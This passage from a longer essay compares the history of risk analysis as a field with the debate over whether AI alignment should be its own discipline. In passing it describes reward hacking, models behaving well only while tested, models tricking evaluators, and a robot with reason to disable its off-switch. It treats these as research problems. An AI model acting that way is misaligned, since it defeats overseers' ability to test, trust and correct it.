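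Suppose people respond exactly as the rats do and a regulator allows a risk of up to one in a million. The risk from 0.3 ppb is ten times that limit under the one-hit model but well within it under the multihit model. If 100 million people were exposed, the two estimates, both from the same experiment, would mean about 1,000 cancers and fewer than 100.

The committee wrote that several such models fit animal data reasonably well, and that it would take an impossibly large experiment to tell them apart. Biologists can reject some curves as implausible, but usually more than one remains. People also don't respond exactly as rats do, so assessors have to convert the dose from rats to people. They can do this by body weight, surface area or in other ways, and this choice alone can change the estimated risk by a factor of up to 35.

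The National Academies committee recommended that agencies write their defaults down in advance and use the same ones everywhere. Otherwise, it pointed out, assessors might make the same choice for chemical after chemical until it became an unwritten rule that outsiders had no way of knowing. They might also pick cautious assumptions for chemicals their agency wanted to ban and lenient ones for the rest. The committee warned that even a suspicion of this could damage an assessment's credibility. A written default is still partly a policy choice, but people can see it and argue with it.

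Congress had asked whether to move the assessors into a separate organisation, and the committee advised against it. The basic problem was a lack of data, which reorganising would not fix, and assessors in a separate body would respond more slowly to regulators' needs. The committee looked at how four agencies arranged the work and found no clear advantage in any structure. It admitted that the agencies differed too much for a good comparison, so its conclusion was mostly informed judgement.

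Still, the advice is relevant to alignment, because people who test an AI model also have to extrapolate from how it behaves in tests to how it will behave with millions of users. An independent institute might extrapolate more honestly than a developer would, but it would still lack the missing data. The distinction between assessment and management has lasted. A later National Academies committee recommended that the EPA keep the Red Book's framework, and by then many other agencies and institutions had adopted the four steps.

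### Thirteen definitions of risk

The Red Book committee had defined its main terms itself, whereas the Society for Risk Analysis tried and failed to get its members to agree on definitions. In 1985 the society asked a committee of eight experts, led by the consultant Lawrence Gratt, to write definitions that everyone could accept. The project was popular. The committee grew to 14 members, 18 others followed its work, and it held special sessions at at least two annual meetings.

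At one point the committee considered 13 definitions of "risk". By mid-1986 it had decided it could not define "risk analysis" to suit all the participants. By March 1987 it had also failed to agree on "hazard", "risk", "risk assessment" and "risk characterization", and thought it was back where it had started. It took on the easier job of explaining how usage differed, but Deisler and Schwing found no sign of activity after a 1988 meeting.

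They blame the subject, because risk, unlike the natural substances chemists study, is a human idea that people in different cultures understand differently. The society's structure probably made agreement harder too, because members stayed in their own professions. Engineers, toxicologists and psychologists each already had a working definition, and would have had to explain any new one to colleagues who had never heard of the society. The Red Book had an easier task because it only had to cover health hazards and four federal agencies.

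In 1993, after three years of drafts, members of the Society for Risk Analysis unanimously approved a definition of "risk analysis" that the society still publishes. Nobody had to give anything up to accept it, because the term was defined broadly enough to include risk assessment, characterization, communication and management, as well as policy relating to risk.

The failure of Gratt's committee seems to have done little harm. The journal kept growing, and regulators and the National Academies spread some common definitions anyway. The same failure might do more harm in a field whose members need to compare results closely.

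### Sections inside older societies

Some risk analysts organised within their own disciplines instead. At the Society of Toxicology's 1988 annual meeting in Dallas, about 60 toxicologists and risk assessors met to start a section on risk assessment. The next day, the society's first poster session on the subject overflowed a small room. The section had 90 members in its first year and over 300 by 1991, making it the society's largest specialist section, according to the society's *History of RASS*.

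The section's members did not have to build a journal, a conference or a membership list from nothing. They could also win recognition from the people who mattered most to a toxicologist's career, because the parent society opened one of its established awards to risk assessors. Eight members of the section had received it by 2007.

Statisticians took the same route. A committee of the American Statistical Association that advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission grew into a section on risk analysis, whose first officers came from universities, General Motors, Los Alamos National Laboratory and the commission itself. In 1994 and 1995 the section's business meetings included just two short talks. The association's *History* records that by 1997 the section was hosting three sessions at the association's main conference and sponsoring or co-sponsoring six more.

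The drawback of a section is that it mostly recruits people who already belong to its parent society. A psychologist who studies why people fear nuclear power has little reason to join a toxicology society, and would be more likely to meet toxicologists at the Society for Risk Analysis. Sections also compete for members. The toxicologists' risk section passed 400 members in 1998, then fell to around 300 when the society created another section for regulation and safety evaluation. An analyst can join both a section and the shared society.

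### The case for a science of risk

Some people wanted risk analysis to be more than a meeting place. McDaniels and Small cite a 1999 history of the field by Rechard, who drew on Cumming's ideas and called risk assessment a "hybrid discipline" rather than a distinct branch of science. McDaniels and Small thought that becoming a discipline could give analysts a common set of tools, but might also narrow the range of people and ideas that made the field interesting. They expected some researchers to keep pulling the field together while others left to form specialities, and they thought this was healthy.

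Terje Aven, a professor at the University of Stavanger in Norway, has made the most sustained case for a separate science. In *An Emerging New Risk Analysis Science* (2017), Aven acknowledged that risk analysis was "not broadly accepted as a science in itself", although people use its methods on problems from health to climate change. The argument resembles the one for statistics. Questions about uncertainty come up whether the hazard is a reactor or a pesticide, so it makes sense to study them in general.

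One way of describing risk in the society's glossary suggests what such a science would contain. It requires assessors to report the consequences, the probability and the strength of the knowledge behind it. This would distinguish two assessors who both put the probability of an accident at 1 in 100,000, one from decades of records and the other from an educated guess. The advice is useful to both engineers and toxicologists, who might not learn it in an ordinary degree.

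Aven also led a later attempt by the society to define its terms, and its council approved the resulting glossary in 2015. His committee succeeded where Gratt's had failed, largely because it accepted from the start that a single set of definitions was unrealistic. The updated version by Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues (2018), *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary*, contains seven definitions of risk. One is "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence", and another is a deviation from a reference value, together with the uncertainties. The committee separated these general ideas from the ways of measuring them, and included only definitions that it found logical and precise.

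The society has also begun to set out what an expert should know. A group under Aven drew up *Core Subjects of Risk Analysis* (2018), which the Society for Risk Analysis (2020) groups under five headings: fundamentals, assessment, perception and communication, management and governance, and solving real problems. Another list, *Risk Analysis: Fundamental Principles* (2018), covers what makes an analysis trustworthy. A field usually needs lists like these before it can have a standard syllabus. But the society was careful not to claim too much agreement. The preface to *Risk Analysis Foundations* (2015) presents that paper as a way to stimulate discussion, without any agreed set of pillars.

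Aven's campaign has had modest success. In *Risk Science Contributions* (2020), he conceded that rather few people, including scientists and managers, knew what risk science was. His University of Stavanger page now gives his title as "professor of risk science" and lists a 2025 paper that takes a "risk science perspective" on environmental impact assessments. But according to a 2025 podcast from the university, risk scientists were still debating at conferences whether risk is the same thing as people's perception of it.

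## The case for making alignment a separate crisis discipline

The case for a separate alignment discipline starts from the belief that machine learning's standards are wrong for alignment research. A shared society would suit people who are content with the standards of their home disciplines. Like Soulé's case for conservation biology, the argument assumes that researchers have to act before they know all the facts. Its supporters argue that AI could do so much harm that people should act on weak evidence, and that machine learning researchers are used to collecting the wrong kind of evidence. They also think machine learning rewards work on today's systems and neglects problems that will arise only in later ones. People stress different parts of this case, and some who worry about neglected problems think alignment researchers are already in too much of a hurry.

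### Acting before there is proof

Suppose some researchers suspect that a new AI model is dangerous. Its developer can release it now or spend another year making it safer. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous. If the model is harmless, the delay was needless and costs C. If it is dangerous, the delay avoids a loss L, after subtracting the cost of the delay itself. On average, waiting is better when

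pL > (1 − p)C

Adding pC to both sides gives p(C + L) > C, so the developer should wait when

p > C/(C + L)

If waiting loses 1 unit of value when the model is harmless and saves 4 when it is harmful, the developer should wait whenever the chance of harm is above 1/5, or 20%. If waiting would save 99 units, the threshold falls to 1/100, or 1%, and the developer should wait even if the model is 98% likely to be harmless.

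Researchers who want to be 95% sure of a danger before they recommend a delay treat needless caution as 19 times as bad as the harm. That standard may be reasonable for a model that recommends films, but it is far too strict when L is large. Evidence also tends to arrive slowly. Suppose the researchers put p at 2% this year, 10% next year, 40% the year after and 95% in the fourth year. With L at 99, they should recommend a delay at once. If they wait for 95%, people will have used the model for three years, and it may take the disaster itself to convince everyone.

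The same threshold makes it hard to declare a model safe, because with L at 99 the developer needs enough evidence to bring p below 1%. Navaie also argues for this asymmetry and quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who wants "very strong evidence before concluding there is nothing to worry about".

The formula has weaknesses. Nobody has the data to calculate p for a catastrophe that has never happened, and people who disagree about AI often disagree about p by a factor of ten or more. If L is large enough, the threshold drops almost to zero, and even a far-fetched danger would justify almost any precaution. The precaution may also fail. Suppose a disaster would mean a loss of 100 and the year's delay means a loss of 1 whatever happens. The threshold is 1% if the extra work is certain to prevent the disaster, but 10% if it has only a one in ten chance of doing so.

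Anyone can use this reasoning, including a machine learning professor or a government official. It supports a separate discipline only if people trained in machine learning are likely to ask for too much proof of danger, or to accept too little proof of safety.

### Evidence that something will not happen

Navaie's paper is the most detailed attempt to show that they do. It splits the contrast between average performance and worst-case safety into two parts: what researchers look for, and whether they report the average or the worst case. A study can get one right and the other wrong. For example, a team might rightly look for dangerous behaviour by attacking a model, but then report only the average result across all the attacks.

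An average score can hide the most serious failures. If one model gives 50 slightly wrong answers in 10,000 and another gives only one bad answer, but that answer helps someone make a weapon, the second model scores better.

Testing for rare failures also requires many trials. Even if the tests perfectly resembled real use, a tester would need about three million trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate was below one in a million. Real tests can't resemble real use that closely, because people can give a general-purpose model a practically unlimited range of inputs. Navaie concludes that no finite set of tests can show such a system to be safe, and wants researchers to make their safety claims easy for outsiders to check and dispute.

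In the pilot, Navaie checked each of ten alignment papers for five practices. Four papers were about training models on human ratings, three about attacking models to find their weaknesses, two about interpretability and one about robustness, meaning how well a model performs on unusual or hostile inputs.

| Practice | Papers out of 10 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reports worst-case results or results under attack | 4 | 16.8–68.7% |
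| Discloses enough for others to examine the work | 1 | 1.8–40.4% |
| Cites an independent check of its central claim | 0 | 0–27.8% |
| Discusses remaining risk or uncertainty | 9 | 59.6–98.2% |
| Reports its results completely | 1 | 1.8–40.4% |

Four of the papers reported worst-case results. Three were about attacks and one was about robustness, topics that are hard to study without such results. The other six papers reported none.

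Ten papers can support only a rough conclusion about independent checks. If half of all alignment papers had one, a random sample of ten would include none about once in a thousand tries. If a tenth had one, that would happen about 35% of the time. So independent checking is almost certainly not the norm, but one paper in ten might well have it. The interval accounts only for chance in which papers were sampled, not for mistakes in judging them, which are harder to catch when one person has judged them all. A larger study, with at least 30 papers and two coders, is under way.

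The pilot's lack of a comparison group matters more for the argument about separation. Navaie didn't code ten ordinary machine learning papers, so nobody can tell from the pilot whether alignment researchers check each other's work more or less than other machine learning researchers do. If alignment researchers picked up bad habits from machine learning, that is a reason to separate, but they have yet to show that they would do better in their own discipline.

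Navaie also scored eight influential alignment papers from 0 to 2 on a set of principles. In the paper's table, the group averages for independent verification are 0, 0.75, 1 and 1, where a 1 means that the researchers checked their own work thoroughly but no outsider did. These scores are poor, but they don't support Navaie's claim that independent verification was near zero in every group.

Navaie's remedy is a code of conduct that becomes stricter as the stakes rise. Someone exploring an idea would mainly have to label guesses as guesses, while someone whose claim might justify releasing a model would have to let outsiders try to prove it wrong. This doesn't require a new discipline, because Navaie wants existing conferences, funders and regulators to adopt the code. Navaie also suggests that funders spend 5 to 10% of their safety research budgets on attempts to refute important claims.

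Supporters of separation can reply that the people who run machine learning conferences have had years to introduce such rules. But if a new alignment journal adopted the code, authors who disliked it could send their papers to NeurIPS. Navaie points out a similar problem for companies: one that adopts strict rules alone bears the cost while its rivals carry on as before.

### Problems that appear only in later systems

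The oldest part of the case dates from the beginnings of AI safety, which *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces to Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worried that AI with general abilities could threaten humanity's existence. In 2000 Yudkowsky co-founded the organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Nobody had built anything like the systems that worried its researchers, so they couldn't run experiments and mostly used mathematics and philosophy. In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, recalls that MIRI's Nate Soares described the method in 2015 as asking what researchers would still be unable to solve if the problem were much simpler.

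Because this work did not clearly fit in a computer science department, much of the discussion took place on the website LessWrong and later on the Alignment Forum. The forum's founders thought that twenty years earlier they might have started a conference or a journal, but that the internet had made a website the better choice.

Soares still thinks most researchers are neglecting the hard part of alignment. He expects that an AI system's abilities will suddenly extend to many new areas and that its good behaviour will not extend equally well. He calls this the "sharp left turn". If he is right, researchers could make today's models very well behaved and learn little about whether their methods will work after that change. In that case, a reviewer who wants to see a method work on an existing model would reward the wrong research.

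Funders can have the same effect if they defer to the parent discipline. In 2017 the foundation Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI and $3.75 million to MIRI. Daniel Dewey, who assessed MIRI's work for the foundation, noted that this kind of research had gained little support among AI researchers. Many of them did not yet take the danger seriously, so their opinion was a questionable guide. But they may have been right that MIRI's mathematics would not help.

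John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, gives the most direct recent argument for separation in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024). He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice studies how to extract a model's knowledge even if someone has tampered with the sensors people use to check it. After a few months she understands why this is hard, sees no way forward and moves to other work. Bob studies debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question to help a person judge the answer. He gets small results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. Wentworth thinks Bob has made no progress on anything that matters, and that after a few hundred cases like these, most of the field is working on whatever is easiest.

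Wentworth wants to recruit people with roughly the skills of a physicist a few years past the doctorate, because he thinks they are more likely to see a way into the hard problems. He wants to give them a community mostly separate from the current one, with its own venues. One example he likes is ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory.

However, Wentworth wants to get away from the existing alignment field. Its members already have their own forums, funders and training programmes, and in his view they still drifted toward easy problems. The story of Alice and Bob doesn't depend on machine learning departments. The same thing could happen in a new discipline, because any funder can see Bob's results more easily than Alice's understanding.

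One reader objected that Wentworth got checkable facts wrong, such as the technical background of the people in a leading training programme. The reader also thought much of what Wentworth dismisses is sensible, since researchers ought to prefer problems they can make progress on. Wentworth allows that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones, though he clearly doesn't believe it.

Ngo also wants some people to become independent of the existing field, emotionally and socially as well as financially. He no longer wants to promote "alignment research" under that name, because people now apply it to so much work that makes models more capable. Both men argue mainly from experience and don't offer data on rejected papers or failed job applications.

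Machine learning also shows some signs of changing. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) acknowledges that designers of learning algorithms have traditionally aimed for accuracy, and proposes making safety a main goal of design. Safety papers have become much more common at the leading conferences. The mainstream no longer ignores safety, but it may still neglect problems that nobody can observe yet.

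### Isolation, jargon and the lack of a test

A common worry is that researchers in a separate discipline would lose touch with working AI systems. In the 2010s Paul Christiano, who later led alignment research at OpenAI, argued that developers might reach human-level AI by scaling up familiar methods, without any new insight into intelligence. He also expected more gradual progress than Yudkowsky did. Ngo is very critical of what Christiano did next, but thinks he has been proved right on both points. This suggests that researchers who reason about future systems from first principles can easily be wrong about what those systems will be like.

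Christiano had been writing on LessWrong since 2010, though, and he published these arguments for the same readers as Yudkowsky. So the separate community produced both the better forecast and the worse one. Its defenders can add that a separate discipline can still study real models, as the Alignment Journal's scope shows.

A crisis discipline may become isolated even if its members intend to avoid it. In 2012, KQED's *Preserving Biodiversity in the Age of Climate Change* reported that Soulé worried conservation biology was getting bogged down in the lab, and that he told young scientists to get out of the lab.

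Private language is a related problem. An outsider can't guess what a "sharp left turn" is, and may suspect that the term hides a weak idea. Navaie cites a 2025 critique by Williams, who warns that alignment researchers' shared style and deference to high-status members could keep out ideas that break with the accepted view. *An Alignment Journal* acknowledges that even the field's name, "AI alignment," is a broad and often contested label.

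The usual reply is that new ideas need new words. The title of Ngo (2026), *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, suggests that the two groups differ in their basic concepts as well as their vocabulary. For example, alignment researchers often talk about a model having goals of its own, which may differ from the score it was trained to maximise. Someone who thinks only in terms of the score has no word for those goals. The reply is fair for a few concepts, but it doesn't justify the rest of the jargon. The journal's plan to have reviewers write a summary of each paper could help, because authors will soon find out if an expert reader can't explain their idea.

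A separate journal might also get little respect. When *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment* proposed one, a reader replied that people treated an existing journal on artificial general intelligence as somewhere to send papers after trying "a real conference". If hiring committees see an alignment journal the same way, young researchers will still need to publish in mainstream venues.

The hardest objection to answer is that nobody has an agreed test of progress in alignment. Machine learning researchers can compare two models on the same benchmark. Alignment is different because, as Leo Gao explains in *leogao's Shortform*, researchers have to tell whether a model is tricking them, and this gets harder as models get smarter. But Gao also points out that nobody can measure capability perfectly. Developers tune their models to the tests, and when a model solves every doctoral-level benchmark,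 people don't conclude that it is as good as someone with a doctorate.

Gao's point makes the difference smaller but doesn't remove it, because a flawed benchmark can still expose a method that doesn't work at all. A discipline without even flawed benchmarks would have to rely more on the opinions of a few respected people, which is risky when its members are few and know each other well. Outside attempts to refute claims, as Navaie proposes, could partly replace benchmarks. They can show that a claim is false, but not that it was about an important problem.

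### Where the comparison with conservation biology fails

When conservation biologists set up their own society, they separated from ecologists and other colleagues who mostly studied nature, while loggers and farmers did most of the damage that caused extinctions. Alignment researchers, by contrast, would be separating from the machine learning researchers who build the systems they are worried about.

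The case for independence is in one way stronger for alignment than it was for conservation biology. Many machine learning researchers earn more and become better known when their systems become more powerful, so they have a reason to play down the danger. In this they are more like the wildlife managers whose funding came from hunting and fishing than like ecologists. But alignment researchers would also lose more by separating. Those who leave a machine learning team may lose the chance to change the model, whereas a biologist who left an ecology department lost little influence over logging companies, because the department had never had much.

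Knowledge also has different effects in conservation biology and AI alignment. A biologist who finds out why spotted owls are dying doesn't help anyone cut down trees faster. But *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* argues that people who understand an AI system well enough to control its aims will also see how to make it more capable, and will probably see that first.

Ngo thinks this has already happened. Alignment researchers at OpenAI helped develop a way of training language models on people's ratings of their answers, which some of them saw as a step toward supervising much more capable systems. The method also made the models far more useful. Raters preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of a version of GPT-3 over 100 times its size. OpenAI then used the method in ChatGPT, which brought many billions of dollars into AI development.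 Christiano, who worked on the method, thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had simply trained it to imitate good conversations. Ngo doubts this, but the disagreement is hard to settle.

A separate discipline would not solve this problem, since developers can read its journal. Its members could keep some findings private, but then outsiders couldn't check them. Navaie suggests a compromise in which researchers show sensitive material to a few trusted outsiders and publicly record that they have withheld it. That might work for a dangerous dataset, but it would be harder to do with a general insight into how models learn, because anyone who understands the insight can use it.

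Conservation biologists could also learn from many past extinctions, and could tell a manager that a population of 20 animals was in serious danger. Alignment researchers have seen models misbehave, but they have no record of catastrophes from which to estimate p, and no equivalent of a minimum population size. A capable model may also detect a test and behave well only while it lasts, a problem biologists don't face when counting owls.

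The word "crisis" doesn't suit everyone who wants a separate field. Soulé wanted biologists to give quick advice based on rules of thumb. Ngo wants alignment researchers to panic less about how soon very advanced AI will arrive and to choose questions that reward deep investigation. Wentworth wants people with years of technical study. An alignment discipline could try to do both, but it would have to hire some people to advise on next month's release and others who might produce nothing useful for ten years.

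## The case for doing alignment inside machine learning

Many people who want alignment to stay inside machine learning agree that the field has had the wrong priorities. They think the field should change them, because its members design AI systems and will keep designing them wherever alignment researchers work. They also think machine learning researchers are unusually good at solving clearly stated technical problems.

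### Bridges that stay up

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of a leading AI textbook, compares AI with civil engineering. Civil engineers don't have a special subject called "bridges that stay up", because a bridge that falls down is a bad bridge. Russell stated his conclusion on the summary slide of *The Future of AI*, a 2021 lecture for Berkeley's AI course: "It isn't 'AI safety' or 'AI Ethics,' it's AI."

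Russell thinks engineers are wrong to give machines a fixed objective, because a more capable machine does more damage if the objective is mistaken. He would make the machine uncertain about what people want, so that it has to learn this from their behavior.

One result from the lecture shows why uncertainty might help. Suppose a robot is considering an action whose value to its owner is *U*, and the robot doesn't know *U*. If it acts, the expected value is E[*U*]. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. It can also wait and let the owner decide. An owner who knows *U* will allow the action when *U* is positive and switch the robot off when it is negative, so waiting is at least as good as either alternative:

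E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

If *U* is equally likely to be +10 or −8, acting is worth 1 on average and waiting is worth 5. A robot already certain of +10 would gain nothing by waiting and might have a reason to disable the switch. The result assumes that the owner judges correctly, and Russell lists imperfect human judgment as an open research problem.

This alignment result uses the ordinary language of AI. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published the work behind it at NeurIPS and IJCAI, two mainstream conferences, so alignment theory can pass mainstream peer review.

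However, Russell wants much more than a new topic at conferences. In a 2020 interview, 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, he said that people would have to "rip out everything we know about AI and start again", at least in some sense. He had just finished a new edition of the textbook, which rejects the fixed-objective model in its first two chapters but still uses it in the technical chapters because the replacement doesn't exist yet. He also suspected that most of the 10,000 deep learning researchers who go to NeurIPS didn't know his argument. He found people who dismissed the danger were often just defensive, and he had collected about 28 of their objections before he stopped listing them in talks.

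The comparison with bridges describes the field Russell would like to have. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), used the same comparison to criticise the field as it is. Barto was interviewed for *Why They're Worried* (2023) about why he had signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. He said a civil engineer with a new way to build a bridge wouldn't "just build a bridge and let the public try it". Another signatory, Alan Winfield, asked people to imagine a railway company that wanted to "move fast and break things".

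Civil engineers also have to follow building codes and satisfy inspectors, and in many countries they need a licence. Moving alignment into a university's machine learning department would copy civil engineers' concern for safety, but it wouldn't give outsiders the power to stop designers.

Some writers go further and treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, the study of how to prevent failures in complex systems. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) accepts that much technical work fits this description, but objects that the definition would exclude other projects that prevent harm from AI. These would presumably include some work by lawyers and philosophers.

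### The warning from computer security

People who favour integration often cite computer security as a warning. If security is somebody else's job, engineers build whatever works, and specialists patch the worst holes later. By then, many other products may depend on the design, making it too disruptive to change.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the internet, whose designers built an academic tool without safety or security in mind. Decades of patches have left its defences incomplete and increasingly complicated. The paper also cites a report for the US Department of Defense that found that about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety come early in development.

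Late repairs may be even harder in machine learning than in ordinary software. A programmer can often find and rewrite the faulty line in an ordinary program, but a trained model may have no such line. If a company finds that its model gives dangerous advice about one drug, it can block questions about that drug, but it may not know whether the model's advice about other drugs is also dangerous.

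This is a good argument for starting alignment work early, but a weaker one for doing it in any particular field. The internet's designers neglected security because they were building a network for academics and didn't expect so many people to depend on it, not because security researchers worked in a separate department. A separate group of alignment researchers could still help at the design stage if developers included them. The 75% figure also doesn't come from studies of AI, so the share for language models could be quite different.

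Hendrycks and colleagues also described the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing made unsafe design choices to keep up with a competitor and pressured inspectors, and two crashes killed 346 people. They argued that nobody should rely on companies and regulators alone, and that researchers should have cheap safety methods ready before companies face competitive pressure. But aircraft designers had treated safety as part of their job for generations, and the crashes still happened. Integration gives people who care about safety a place on the design team, but others can still overrule them.

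### Turning alignment into machine learning problems

In the mid-2010s, a machine learning student who wanted to work on alignment would have found a lot of philosophy and some difficult mathematics, but few experiments to run. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues tried to change that in 2016 with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They described five kinds of accident that researchers could study with existing methods, and illustrated them with an imaginary cleaning robot.

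| Problem | What the cleaning robot might do |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because this lets it clean faster |
| Reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task) | Cover a mess so that it can no longer see it |
| Scalable oversight (supervising a system when checking is expensive) | Throw away a phone with the rubbish, because it can't ask its owner about every object |
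| Safe exploration | Try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift (conditions that differ from those in training) | Use habits from an office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

None of these accidents requires a robot cleverer than people. A researcher who thought talk of human extinction was silly could still work on them, and a student could simulate small versions and publish the results.

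Hendrycks and colleagues updated the strategy five years later for much larger models. They divided the work into robustness, monitoring, alignment and external safety. Monitoring means detecting when a model is unreliable or has hidden abilities, and external safety covers dangers from how people handle models, such as cyberattacks.

Monitoring is the clearest example of why this strategy is useful. "When should we trust this model?" is too vague to test in an experiment, but researchers can measure whether the model's confidence is accurate, which is part of the question. If a model gives 1,000 answers with 90% confidence in each, about 900 should be right. If only 750 are, the model is overconfident by 15 percentage points, and researchers can test whether a new training method reduces that gap.

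But a problem that is easy to measure may not be the one that matters. Hendrycks and colleagues pointed out that much research on attacks let the attacker make only tiny changes to an image. A real attacker who wants to get past a copyright filter can rotate the picture. They accepted that simplified problems help researchers make progress, but warned against concentrating on any single one.

In 2022 Hendrycks and a co-author expanded these ideas into an approach they called Pragmatic AI Safety. They admitted that machine learning's system of conferences and citations is flawed, but thought the field had the best record of solving technical problems in AI. Its researchers break a distant goal into small problems, agree on a measure for each, and let many teams compete. The two thought theory had a worse record. In the 1980s, for instance, many able people treated computer vision as applied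 mathematics, but the later breakthroughs came from large datasets and neural networks.

They also answered the worry that research on current models will soon be out of date. New methods in machine learning do regularly replace old ones, and someone who cared about AI safety in the late 2000s could hardly have invented a technique still in use today. But that person could have trained students or built a dataset, and either might have lasted. Perhaps this is the best argument for working in the mainstream when nobody knows what later systems will look like.

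They also emphasised safety culture, meaning the habits and pressures that determine whether people in an organisation take warnings seriously. A good technical method is useless if managers ignore its results. These habits also have to spread among the people who build AI, including those in China, and a small separate profession can't spread them on its own.

The leading conferences have since moved in the direction these researchers wanted, and by 2026 about one in twelve accepted papers was on safety. It is hard to say how much the agendas contributed, because companies also began selling language models to the public in those years, which gave researchers many other reasons to study how these models fail. Most of the safety papers also aren't about alignment in the narrow sense, so the strategy may have done more to make safety respectable than to get people to work on the hardest problems.

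Acceptance at these conferences is also a fairly noisy sign of quality. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS had two committees independently review the same tenth of the submissions. Each committee rejected 57% of the papers the other accepted. If both had chosen at random, the figure would have been 77.5%. Alignment researchers who publish there gain a credential that hiring committees recognise, but they shouldn't expect reviewers to catch most mistakes.

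*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) uses case studies of real failures to suggest that researchers neglect mistakes in ordinary engineering, such as poor testing, bad maintenance or a careless description of the task. This supports integration, but with the engineers who build and maintain products, who may not publish research. The paper also argues that a small group of developers shouldn't decide alone what counts as safe when AI affects the wider public, a problem that moving alignment researchers into machine learning wouldn't fix.

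### How much academics help without trying

Around 2020, people often justified spending on AI safety by pointing out how few researchers worked on it. One estimate from 2017 was fewer than 100 in the world. Gavin Leech, then a doctoral student, replied in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* that such counts left out academics whose ordinary research happened to help. He estimated their share of academic AI research with this formula:

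SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

- C is the share of AI research that aims to make systems more capable.
- S is the share that aims at short-term safety, meaning the safety of current systems.
- CS is the share of capabilities research that also helps short-term safety. Making a system resistant to noisy data, for example, makes it both more useful and safer.
- SL is the share of short-term safety research that also helps long-term safety, meaning control over extremely advanced AI.
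- SR is the resulting share of all academic AI research that helps long-term safety.

SL appears in both terms, so the formula can be written as SR = SL × (C × CS + S). Halving SL halves SR, whatever the other values are.

Leech put his guesses for these values in a linked spreadsheet, warned against trusting its average results, and asked readers to try their own values. Round numbers are enough to illustrate the model. Suppose C is 80%, CS is 10% and S is 5%, which makes the part in brackets 0.13. Suppose also that 90,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI, which is near the middle of Leech's estimate of 84,000 to 103,000. He assumed that a unit of this indirect work is worth one-fifth as much as a unit of work aimed directly at advanced AI, so the last column divides by five.

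| SL | Academics whose work helps long-term safety | Equivalent number of dedicated researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,850 | 1,170 |
| 20% | 2,340 | 468 |
| 5% | 585 | 117 |
| 1% | 117 | 23 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 |

Leech cited a review of the dedicated field that covered about 110 researchers who had published in 2019. With these values, the academic contribution equals theirs when SL is just under 5%. If SL is 20%, academics were already doing most of the useful work, and if it is 1%, they hardly mattered. Leech concluded that the academic contribution was at least of the same order as the dedicated one. He was confident that it was notable, but not in any particular number.

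The value of SL depends on whether the safety problems of today's systems resemble those of much more powerful ones. Leech acknowledged that the two might be separate kinds of problem, which would put SL close to zero. People who expect Soares's "sharp left turn" have reason to set it very low.

Readers of the post mostly thought the 80% discount was too small. One guessed that the 110 dedicated researchers did about 70% of the valuable work, which would mean academics did the equivalent of 47 people's work. With the values above and SL at 50%, the discount would be about 99%. The same reader thought alignment needed people who were really trying to solve it. Another pointed out that nobody would say animal welfare gets plenty of attention just because many academics study animals.

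Leech's examples gave the critics some support. He named several academic ideas from about two decades that had proved useful, including inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what people want from what they do. But he thought two contributions made by dedicated researchers by 2019 were more significant than any of these. When a reader pointed this out, Leech replied that his academic examples were only ones he had happened across.

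The estimate still helps the case for integration, because it counts only the help that academics give by accident. It leaves out senior professors who could train alignment students, academics' influence on policy, and their access to government money. The discount would shrink or disappear for any academics who started working on alignment deliberately. By the same numbers, persuading 1% of 90,000 academics to switch would add 900 people, several times the size of the dedicated field at the time.

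### When safety research makes AI more capable

The main objection to doing alignment inside machine learning is capability spillover, which happens when safety work also makes AI more powerful or easier to sell. Critics most often cite training models on human ratings. Spillover is a particular risk for alignment researchers in machine learning because their colleagues reward better performance and their methods often improve both safety and capability.

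Hendrycks and his co-author took the objection seriously in 2022. They wanted safety researchers to leave work on general capabilities to others, and to show by measurement that a new method made a model safer without making it more capable in general. They thought intuition was a poor guide because even experts can't foresee what a machine learning project will lead to.

*Safetywashing* (2024) applied this kind of check to the benchmarks. It measured how strongly dozens of chat models' scores on common safety benchmarks correlated with the models' general capabilities and with the computing power used to train them. The correlation with capabilities is close to 1 if more capable models consistently get higher safety scores, and close to 0 if there is no such pattern.

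Here are four imaginary models with scores on two imaginary safety tests:

| Model | General capability | Safety test A | Safety test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 45 | 60 |
| 2 | 50 | 56 | 45 |
| 3 | 60 | 64 | 62 |
| 4 | 70 | 75 | 49 |

Capability has a correlation of about 0.998 with test A and about −0.25 with test B. A developer who trains a fifth model with a capability of 80 can expect a score of about 84 or 85 on test A without doing any safety research. Advertising that higher score as progress on safety would be safetywashing. A score of 92 would be more interesting, because capability alone wouldn't explain the last seven or eight points.

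The study found that many real safety benchmarks are like test A. This is a problem for the strategy of 2016 and 2021, which relied on giving machine learning researchers scores to improve. If the scores rise anyway as models get bigger, thousands of researchers can compete to raise them while adding little to safety.

The paper also points out that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. A test that gave every model a random score would have a correlation near zero. Researchers still need a separate argument that a benchmark measures something dangerous.

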